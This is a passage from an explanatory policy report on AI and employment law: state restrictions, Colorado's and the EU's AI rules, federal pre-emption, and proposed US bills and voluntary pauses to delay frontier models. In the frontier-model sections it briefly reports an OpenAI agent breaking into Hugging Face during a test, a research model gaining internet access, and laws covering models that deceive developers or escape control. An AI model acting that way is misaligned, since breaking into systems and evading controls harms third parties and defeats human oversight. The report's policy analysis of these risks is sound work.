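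This is a small selection of famous cases. Lift operators and telephone operators also served local customers, but machines replaced nearly all of them. A restriction is easier to maintain when the work is local, but some group must still want it enough to defend it, as station owners did in New Jersey and strong unions did on the railways. A small cost to each customer also helps.

Much of the work that AI can do can be bought from another state or country. Suppose a bookkeeper in New Jersey keeps the accounts of a restaurant chain from home. If the state banned companies from replacing their bookkeepers with software, the chain could end the contract and send its records, without any border inspection, to an accounting firm in Delaware or India that uses AI. The bookkeeper would lose the work anyway, and New Jersey would also lose whatever jobs and taxes the accounting firm provided.

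New Jersey could make bookkeeping harder to move out of state by regulating the businesses that buy it. For example, it could require every restaurant in the state to have a licensed person there check and sign its accounts. A chain could avoid this rule only by closing its New Jersey restaurants. Illinois similarly restricted AI therapy for people in the state, wherever the provider is based. But checking accounts takes much less time than keeping them, so one licensed reviewer might replace twenty bookkeepers.

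A bedside nurse, like a petrol station attendant, has to work on site. A hospital in California can't have a nurse in India turn a patient over or change a dressing. California also sets minimum staffing ratios, such as one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, and an inspector can count the nurses on a shift. If software took over the nurses' paperwork, the hospital would still need the same number of nurses for the same number of patients. The ratio would not protect a nurse who answers a telephone advice line, because that work can be done elsewhere as easily as a bookkeeper's.

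Restrictions are therefore easiest to maintain for work that today's AI is least able to do. The young workers whose employment has fallen are concentrated in occupations such as software development and customer service, where companies can send most of the work abroad in seconds. Driving is an important exception because AI can do some of it, but the work has to be done locally. Taxi passengers in Boston need a local car, so the city or state could require human drivers for as long as voters were willing to pay the fares.

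## Competition between jurisdictions and federal override of state law

A rule raises employers' costs, and some employers could avoid it by moving or by buying services from another state. If they can do so easily, legislators may postpone the rule, narrow it or never pass it, even before any work leaves. This pressure on legislators is known as regulatory competition.

Suppose a state's AI rules cost an insurer $200,000 a year, and moving its claims office to another state would cost $5 million. The insurer would need 25 years to recover the cost of moving, so it would probably stay. But an insurer choosing where to open a new office has no moving cost to recover, so $200,000 a year might affect its choice. Legislators don't know these figures, so a threat to leave can sway them even if the company would never carry it out.

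Sometimes the strictest rule spreads instead. If a market is too valuable to leave and one version of a product is cheaper to make than two, companies may follow that market's rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products and privacy policies around the world. California's limits on car exhaust had a similar influence within the United States.

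One state's rules about AI at work can spread to other states through software. A vendor that adds a bias test to its hiring program for customers in one state may give the test to all its customers. Employers can more easily vary their own procedures by state. A company that has a person check dismissals in California can skip the check in Florida.

### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, including hiring. Employers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to HR Dive, they would have needed a risk management programme and, for each system, an impact assessment repeated every year and within 90 days of any modification.

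Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law but warned, in a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. Less than a month later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez promised to revise the law. In their open letter, published by the State of Colorado (2024), they reported that local businesses feared high costs, job losses and trouble raising capital. The officials wanted the world to know that Colorado was "open for business", and they were willing to delay the law so that it would match other states' rules.

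Colorado legislators failed to agree on amendments to the state's AI law in 2025, so they moved its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on the suits. Both accounts may be right, because a temporary order doesn't decide whether a law is valid.

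Polis signed the replacement on May 14. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill first passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. The table compares employers' duties under the two laws.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty; older discrimination law still applies |
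| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notice that the employer uses the software | Required | Required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, and an appeal to a person where technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, and a right to request human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must offer 60 days to fix a fixable violation until 2030 |
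| Start date | February 1, 2026, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Colorado's replacement law still regulates hiring, which California's SB 947 does not. Colorado has also adopted rules that may avoid a gap in New York City's law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that software may "materially influence" a decision if the person deciding merely reviews its output. So a Colorado employer can't safely assume that the law doesn't apply just because its recruiters treat a score as one factor among many.

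Business groups wanted another delay. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules. As of early December 2026, the law is still due to start on January 1, 2027.

#### Whether companies would have left

The 2024 letter shows that Colorado's leaders worried about losing business, but there is much less evidence that companies would have left. In February 2026 Palantir, a data company with many military and intelligence customers, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. In a filing the same day, it warned that complying with obligations like Colorado's could be "difficult, onerous, and costly", according to Colorado Politics' *Potential clues?* (2026). Palantir gave few details about the move, so the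 law may have been one reason among several.

Polis said Palantir had about 500 employees in Denver. The Common Sense Institute, a think tank, projected that Colorado would lose 724 jobs if they left, including jobs at suppliers. Denver7's *Departure of Colorado's largest public company Palantir could mean economic pain* reports that the institute had also projected that the state could lose 30,000 technology jobs because of the AI law. Nobody could check that projection against experience because the 2024 law never took effect.

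The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to anyone "doing business in this state" who used high-risk AI, and it protected Colorado residents, so a company could not have escaped the law just by moving its headquarters. A company in Miami that screened applicants in Denver would have had the same duties as one based in Denver. To avoid those duties, it would have had to stop using the software for Colorado residents or stop doing business in the state.

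Concern about competitiveness probably prompted Colorado to revise its AI law, since the state's leaders promised the revision almost two years before xAI sued. They also objected to the law's broad definition of AI and its burden on small companies. The lawsuit and the approaching June deadline then gave legislators a reason to act quickly.

Polis later supported pre-empting state AI laws for several years while Congress wrote a national law, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. This makes sense for a governor worried about regulatory competition, because an employer can't avoid a national rule by moving to another state.

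### The EU's rules on AI at work

The EU's AI Act applies to all 27 member states, so France can't attract employers from Germany by dropping the Act's requirements. But the EU competes with the United States and China for investment.

The 2024 Act classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to monitor their performance, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The software's provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must:

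- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

These duties were scheduled to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date for high-risk employment systems to December 2, 2027. It does not change the ban on emotion recognition at work.

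The 16-month postponement will also exempt some software for much longer. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring program in 2029 and owe none of these duties, as long as the vendor first sold it in the EU before December 2027 and had not significantly redesigned it. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Vendors often update their software, so many may lose the exemption, but the exemption also gives vendors a reason to avoid major changes.

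The official reason for the delay is that the EU wasn't ready. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the Act. According to the regulation, these delays would have raised costs so much that keeping the August date was no longer justified. The regulation mentions competitiveness separately, in a passage about companies that must follow both the AI Act and product safety laws.

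Competitiveness played a larger role in the politics. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) traces the package to a wider campaign to cut regulation. The campaign drew on a report in which Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned that heavy regulation can put EU companies at a disadvantage. Business and the US government had also opposed European technology rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025). The late standards were a real problem, but an EU less worried about competitiveness might have kept the date and enforced the duties leniently at first.

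The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million in administrative costs, less than 50 cents per EU resident. Savings this small would rarely justify moving an office. An employer would also gain little by buying software from an American vendor, because the Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Officials had more reason to worry that the rules would slow European companies' adoption of AI or discourage start-ups.

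The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. Niestadt notes that one technology industry group asked for fixed dates instead, and the final law has them. The duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU votes for another delay.

Colorado's 2024 law, like the EU's, relied on a category of high-risk AI. If both had taken effect in mid-2026, vendors might have found it cheaper to build one product that met both standards. Instead, Colorado dropped its version and the EU postponed its own, so vendors had little reason to offer the same protections everywhere.

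### Federal attempts to override state law

A federal rule could end competition between US states over AI, but Congress can also cancel state laws without replacing them. Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, which is known as pre-emption. Congress can write pre-emption into a statute, or a court can infer it, for example when nobody could obey both laws.

In 2025 the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill. The House text named automated decision systems, so it would have blocked enforcement of both New York City's bias audits and Colorado's law. It offered no federal rules on hiring software in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI*, 2026).

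President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and made states with such laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

#### What an executive order can do

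An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies. It can't repeal a state statute or stop a state's attorney general from enforcing one. Each of the order's methods therefore depends on someone other than the president:

- The Justice Department can sue a state, but it has to convince a court that the law is invalid.
- An agency can pre-empt state law with a regulation only if Congress has given it the power to do so.
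- An agency can withhold money from a state only on conditions that Congress has set or allowed. A state can also give up the money and keep its law.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on state laws like Colorado's 2024 act, arguing that existing federal rules implicitly pre-empt them where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree.

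The order can still influence states even though it cannot overrule their laws. A legislature may weaken a law to avoid an expensive lawsuit or protect the state's broadband funding. Colorado replaced its law less than three weeks after the Justice Department intervened, although the state's leaders had promised changes long before Trump signed the order.

#### Security as an argument against a hiring law

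The Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 law on equal protection grounds, arguing that it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. But in the press release from the Justice Department (2026), Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate also claimed that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security" and linked success in the AI race to removing barriers to adoption across the economy.

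The federal government has therefore already used the security argument against a law that covered hiring. The press release doesn't explain how an employer's yearly impact assessment would weaken the armed forces or slow a training run. The argument is stronger against the 2024 law's duties on developers, because those could have changed how companies design products for the whole country. It is weak against a rule that lets rejected applicants ask for a person to review the decision.

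#### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto or to reach the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes that the executive order and the task force remain in place.

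Blair Levin, a telecommunications policy expert, predicted a deadlock before the election, with Democrats refusing any bill that broadly overrides state laws and Trump refusing any bill that leaves those laws in place.

The main proposals in Congress have become much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would freeze state rules on AI development for three years but let states regulate how people use AI. Their later FRONTIER Act would also preserve state rules for companies that use AI. In November Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protects people more than federal law does.

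Under these proposals, California could still require human review of dismissals, and New York could still forbid public employers from replacing their staff with software. It is unclear who counts as a developer. An insurer that built its own program to rank job applicants might argue that it was a developer and that a state could not add to its duties.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of pre-emption argue that complying with 50 sets of rules costs too much. At a December 2026 debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting duties (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. Small businesses have fewer sales over which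 to spread these costs, and some might withdraw from the strictest states.

Another argument for federal override is democratic. If a vendor redesigns its hiring software to satisfy Colorado law, employers in Ohio may pay for the change even though Ohioans can't vote in Colorado. The security argument is that conflicting state rules slow the spread of AI and reduce the income of companies the country needs to stay ahead of its rivals.

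State rules on hiring software often differ without conflicting. An employer that recruits remote staff in New York City and Colorado can follow both sets of rules by commissioning a bias audit for New York City and offering human review for Colorado, though this costs more than following one rule. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argued at the debate that states can test different approaches before Congress chooses one. He also objected to freezing state law for three years, which is a long time in AI.

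Pre-emption without a federal standard faces a stronger objection, because it leaves no rule specific to AI in employment. Under the 2025 moratorium, an applicant rejected by biased software could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law. But the employer would not have had to disclose that it used software, so the applicant might never have known they had grounds to sue. The high cost of complying with many rules is a reason to replace them with one good rule. It justifies having no rule only if even a single rule would cost more than the protection is worth.

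Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. A federal minimum would limit how far states could undercut one another. It would not give companies the uniformity they want, because states could still add requirements.

### The constitutional limit on state laws

Even if Congress does nothing, a court can strike down a state law that interferes too much with trade between states. The Supreme Court has long inferred this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce. Courts almost always strike down laws that favour local businesses over those from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they usually uphold a law that treats both alike, unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

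xAI used this limit against Colorado. It argued that the 2024 law regulated companies outside the state and burdened interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes such claims harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost of building larger pens. The producers accepted that the law treated Californian and other farmers alike, but argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders.

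All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. The producers also lost under the *Pike* test, but only by five votes to four, and the justices in the majority gave different reasons. Some thought judges have no way to weigh the welfare of pigs against money, and others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden on interstate commerce. The four dissenters would have let the claim continue, so a company with better evidence of the burden might win a future case.

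Ordinary state rules on hiring software would probably survive a claim that they burden interstate commerce too heavily. Offering human review to applicants in Colorado is a lighter burden than rebuilding barns in Iowa to meet California's pork rules, which the Supreme Court let stand in *Ross*. The Court also rejected a similar argument from the railways when it upheld Arkansas's full-crew laws. However, *Ross* does not let a state regulate a transaction that has no connection to it, so Colorado could not tell a Florida company how to hire Floridians for jobs in Florida.

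### When an employer buys the banned service elsewhere

The effect of a ban depends heavily on its wording, as in the case of the New Jersey bookkeeper who lost work to a Delaware accounting firm. New Jersey could word a ban in at least three ways.

| What the law forbids | Could a New Jersey restaurant chain buy AI bookkeeping from Delaware? | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for bookkeeping inside New Jersey | Yes | Low |
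| Buying AI bookkeeping for a business in New Jersey, wherever the seller is | No | Moderate |
| Buying bookkeeping from anyone outside New Jersey | No | Very high |

A ban on using AI inside the state is easy to defend in court but would still let the chain use the Delaware firm. A ban on buying AI bookkeeping is closer to California's pork law, because it restricts what people in the state may buy according to how the seller produced it and treats Newark and Delaware firms the same. *Ross* suggests that New Jersey could pass such a law, although an accounting firm could still argue that the burden was excessive.

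Enforcing it would be much harder than enforcing the pork law. An inspector can measure a pig's pen but can't tell by looking at a set of accounts whether a person or a program prepared it. New Jersey could require sellers to certify that people did the work, and punish the chain for buying without a certificate. A suspiciously low price might be the best sign that a certificate is false.

Even perfect enforcement might not save the New Jersey bookkeeper's job. Since less than 3% of Americans live in New Jersey, the Delaware firm could hire a few people to serve its clients there and keep using AI for everyone else. The law would then preserve some bookkeeping jobs, but perhaps in Delaware. A software company that didn't want to pay for human bookkeeping could also move its whole office out of New Jersey.

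Only the ban on buying from outside New Jersey would keep the work there, and a court would almost certainly strike it down because it favours local workers. A rule requiring a licensed person in New Jersey to check each restaurant's accounts would carry some of the same risk if its purpose was to exclude accountants elsewhere. Requiring a New Jersey licence that accountants anywhere could earn would be legally safer, but the restaurant could then hire a reviewer in Delaware.

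## Legal powers to delay the most capable AI models

A government that can't stop restaurants from buying AI bookkeeping software might want to delay the model behind it. As of early December 2026, no US statute gives an official a general power to delay AI models. State laws require frontier AI companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, and federal law can restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The federal government would almost certainly need a new law to make an American company postpone training or releasing a model.

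### What existing law allows

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act starts on January 1, 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the California and New York laws, a reportable incident can include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

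These laws can punish a company for hiding a danger, but they don't let a state official delay a model's release. For example, if a company finds in testing that its new model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and its published framework rules out releasing such a model, California can fine the company for releasing it anyway. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law restricts companies most when they have chosen strict frameworks.

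In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Federal export powers mostly slow down foreign developers. Since November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would require the department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving some licences, giving Congress time to block them. Neither measure would stop an American company from training and selling a model within the United States.

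Emergency powers are also poorly suited to delaying AI models. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports on a December speech in which the senator urged Congress to act immediately, but a senator's declaration has no legal effect. A president's declaration would allow the use of only those powers that Congress has written into particular statutes, such as the power to block dealings with foreigners. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against an AI company in 2026, exists mainly to get supplies to the government faster.

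A president who ordered a halt without a statute would face an obstacle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. An agency that relied on an old statute to order a halt would face a similar problem. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance.

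In practice, companies already wait for the federal government to some extent. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. A company can legally skip the vetting, but one that wants federal contracts may feel it has to take part.

Local governments can delay data centres by refusing planning permission. In the November elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A developer that one county turns away can apply in another, so these measures will probably slow the growth of computing power only if many places adopt them.

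### Bills before Congress

Three detailed bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The table also includes two broader proposals associated with Sanders.

| Proposal | What would trigger the restriction | Who would decide | How long it would last |
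|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the secretary could renew |
| MONITOR Act | Any release of a covered model | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Until the regulator approves |
| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger, or progress beyond set bounds | Commerce Secretary and the department's AI testing centre | Until the company satisfies them |
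| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Congress, in the act itself | Permanently |
| Data-centre moratorium | Construction of new AI data centres | Congress, in the act itself | Until national safeguards are in place |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of such a model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

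The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help someone make or release a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Job losses don't count, so the secretary would have no grounds for an order if a new model allowed every insurer in the country to dismiss its claims clerks. The definition also leaves out risks from lawful federal activity, so the armed forces' lawful use of a model couldn't justify an order either.

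According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new one. A provisional order followed by a final order could make the company wait up to 135 days without a renewal. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

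A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $900 million for one violation that lasted the whole of a 90-day order. The bill's top tier covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so some might consider the fine worth paying to stay ahead. Wilful violations would also be crimes, and the threat of prosecution would probably worry executives more than the fine.

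The July text would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could not use an emergency statute to avoid the hearing and the time limits. Trahan's November revision sets no binding federal safety standards, but it keeps a power to block dangerous models.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

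Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not have covered that break-in, because the agent was using an unreleased model and the break-in began during a test. The bill applies to systems offered to customers and to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

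#### Licensing and limits on progress

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may go ahead unless the government stops it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with too few staff could therefore delay a harmless model by reviewing it slowly. OpenAI openly advocated a similar idea, licensing powerful models, in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

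The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Unlike the other two bills, it directly addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build its own successor. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them.

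Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits on progress would start in about September 2028, though the secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

#### A ban on superintelligence and a halt to data centres

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their definition, which includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A court would need to know which humans and which tasks the definition refers to. Some current models beat most mathematicians at proving theorems but misread pictures that a child could describe. A company could argue that its model was not superintelligent as long as the model failed at something people find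 easy.

The moratorium on new data centres that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed is easier to define because an inspector can see a building site. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. If computing power became scarce, they might reserve more of it for training and charge customers more for the rest. The moratorium could then slow the use of AI in workplaces before it slowed the development of new models.

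Obernolte hoped to combine several AI bills for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill would probably also need President Trump's signature, and in September he dismissed calls for a slowdown.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause in AI development but asks Congress for a speed limit. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The wait would give people time to study a model before the company used it to help build its successor.

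During the proposed 60-day wait to use a new model, researchers could keep building the next one with the older model, so the company would lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them. If a company normally takes 180 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, stopping all work for 60 days would lengthen the cycle to 240 days. The proposed wait would lengthen it by less.

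If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, 60 days with the old model achieve as much as 40 days with the new one. The company then has 140 days of work left, so the cycle takes 200 days.

| Waiting period | Cycle if all work stopped | Cycle if the new model is 1.5 times as fast | Cycle if the new model is 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| 14 days | 194 days | 185 days | 189 days |
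| 60 days | 240 days | 200 days | 220 days |
| 90 days | 270 days | 210 days | 240 days |

Even a factor of 1.5 may be too high for current models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That speedup includes everything AI contributes, and one new model probably adds only part of it.

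The wait would matter more if AI made research much faster. If the cycle shrank to 30 days and each new model made research three times as fast, a 60-day wait would lengthen it to 70 days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

#### How much time it would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The delays can exceed the waiting period because the wait applies to each successive model.

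Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by upgrading its models in small steps.

Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. The waiting period would provide a few months unless the agency extended it. If Lifland is right, it would still delay the loss of office jobs more than SB 951, California's law on layoff notices, which adds no delay. It would do so only by slowing research, because a call centre could start using a new model on the day of its release, while the developer's own researchers were still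 waiting.

#### Objections to the speed limit

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei wants to give officials a kill switch but doesn't explain who would control those officials. Le Pogam also expects the largest AI companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A law could limit a regulator's power with the safeguards in the FRONTIER Act, such as orders that expire and a hearing at which the government has to prove its case. The concern that regulation would favor incumbents is harder to answer, because a large company may persuade the regulator to adopt tests that suit its own methods, and a growing competitor would then have to copy those methods. Start-ups would have some protection, since a waiting period would not affect them until they trained a frontier model,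 and the FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for companies with over $5 billion in revenue.

AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that any wording could stop a determined company from gaming them. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another for its real decisions. A waiting period would be just as easy to evade. For example, it would exempt safety research, and a company could describe almost any work on making a model more reliable as safety research.

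### Delays that companies chose

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

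OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, when a new model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it to improve future models' capabilities.

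Stopping is technically possible, even for companies with billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The main drawback is a smaller lead over competitors. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

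The delays may have had little effect on the overall pace. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Voluntary delays also leave competitors free to continue. The companies could agree to slow down together, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is one obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. A statute could exempt a safety agreement or impose the same delay on every company.

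### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
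- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work.

The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

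Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The accord sets no fine for missing the deadline and provides no way to stop a late company's next training run. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might break consumer protection law, but that would be true without the accord. None of the accord's four commitments requires delay, so a company could meet them all while training models as fast as it can.

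### Finding out whether a company has complied

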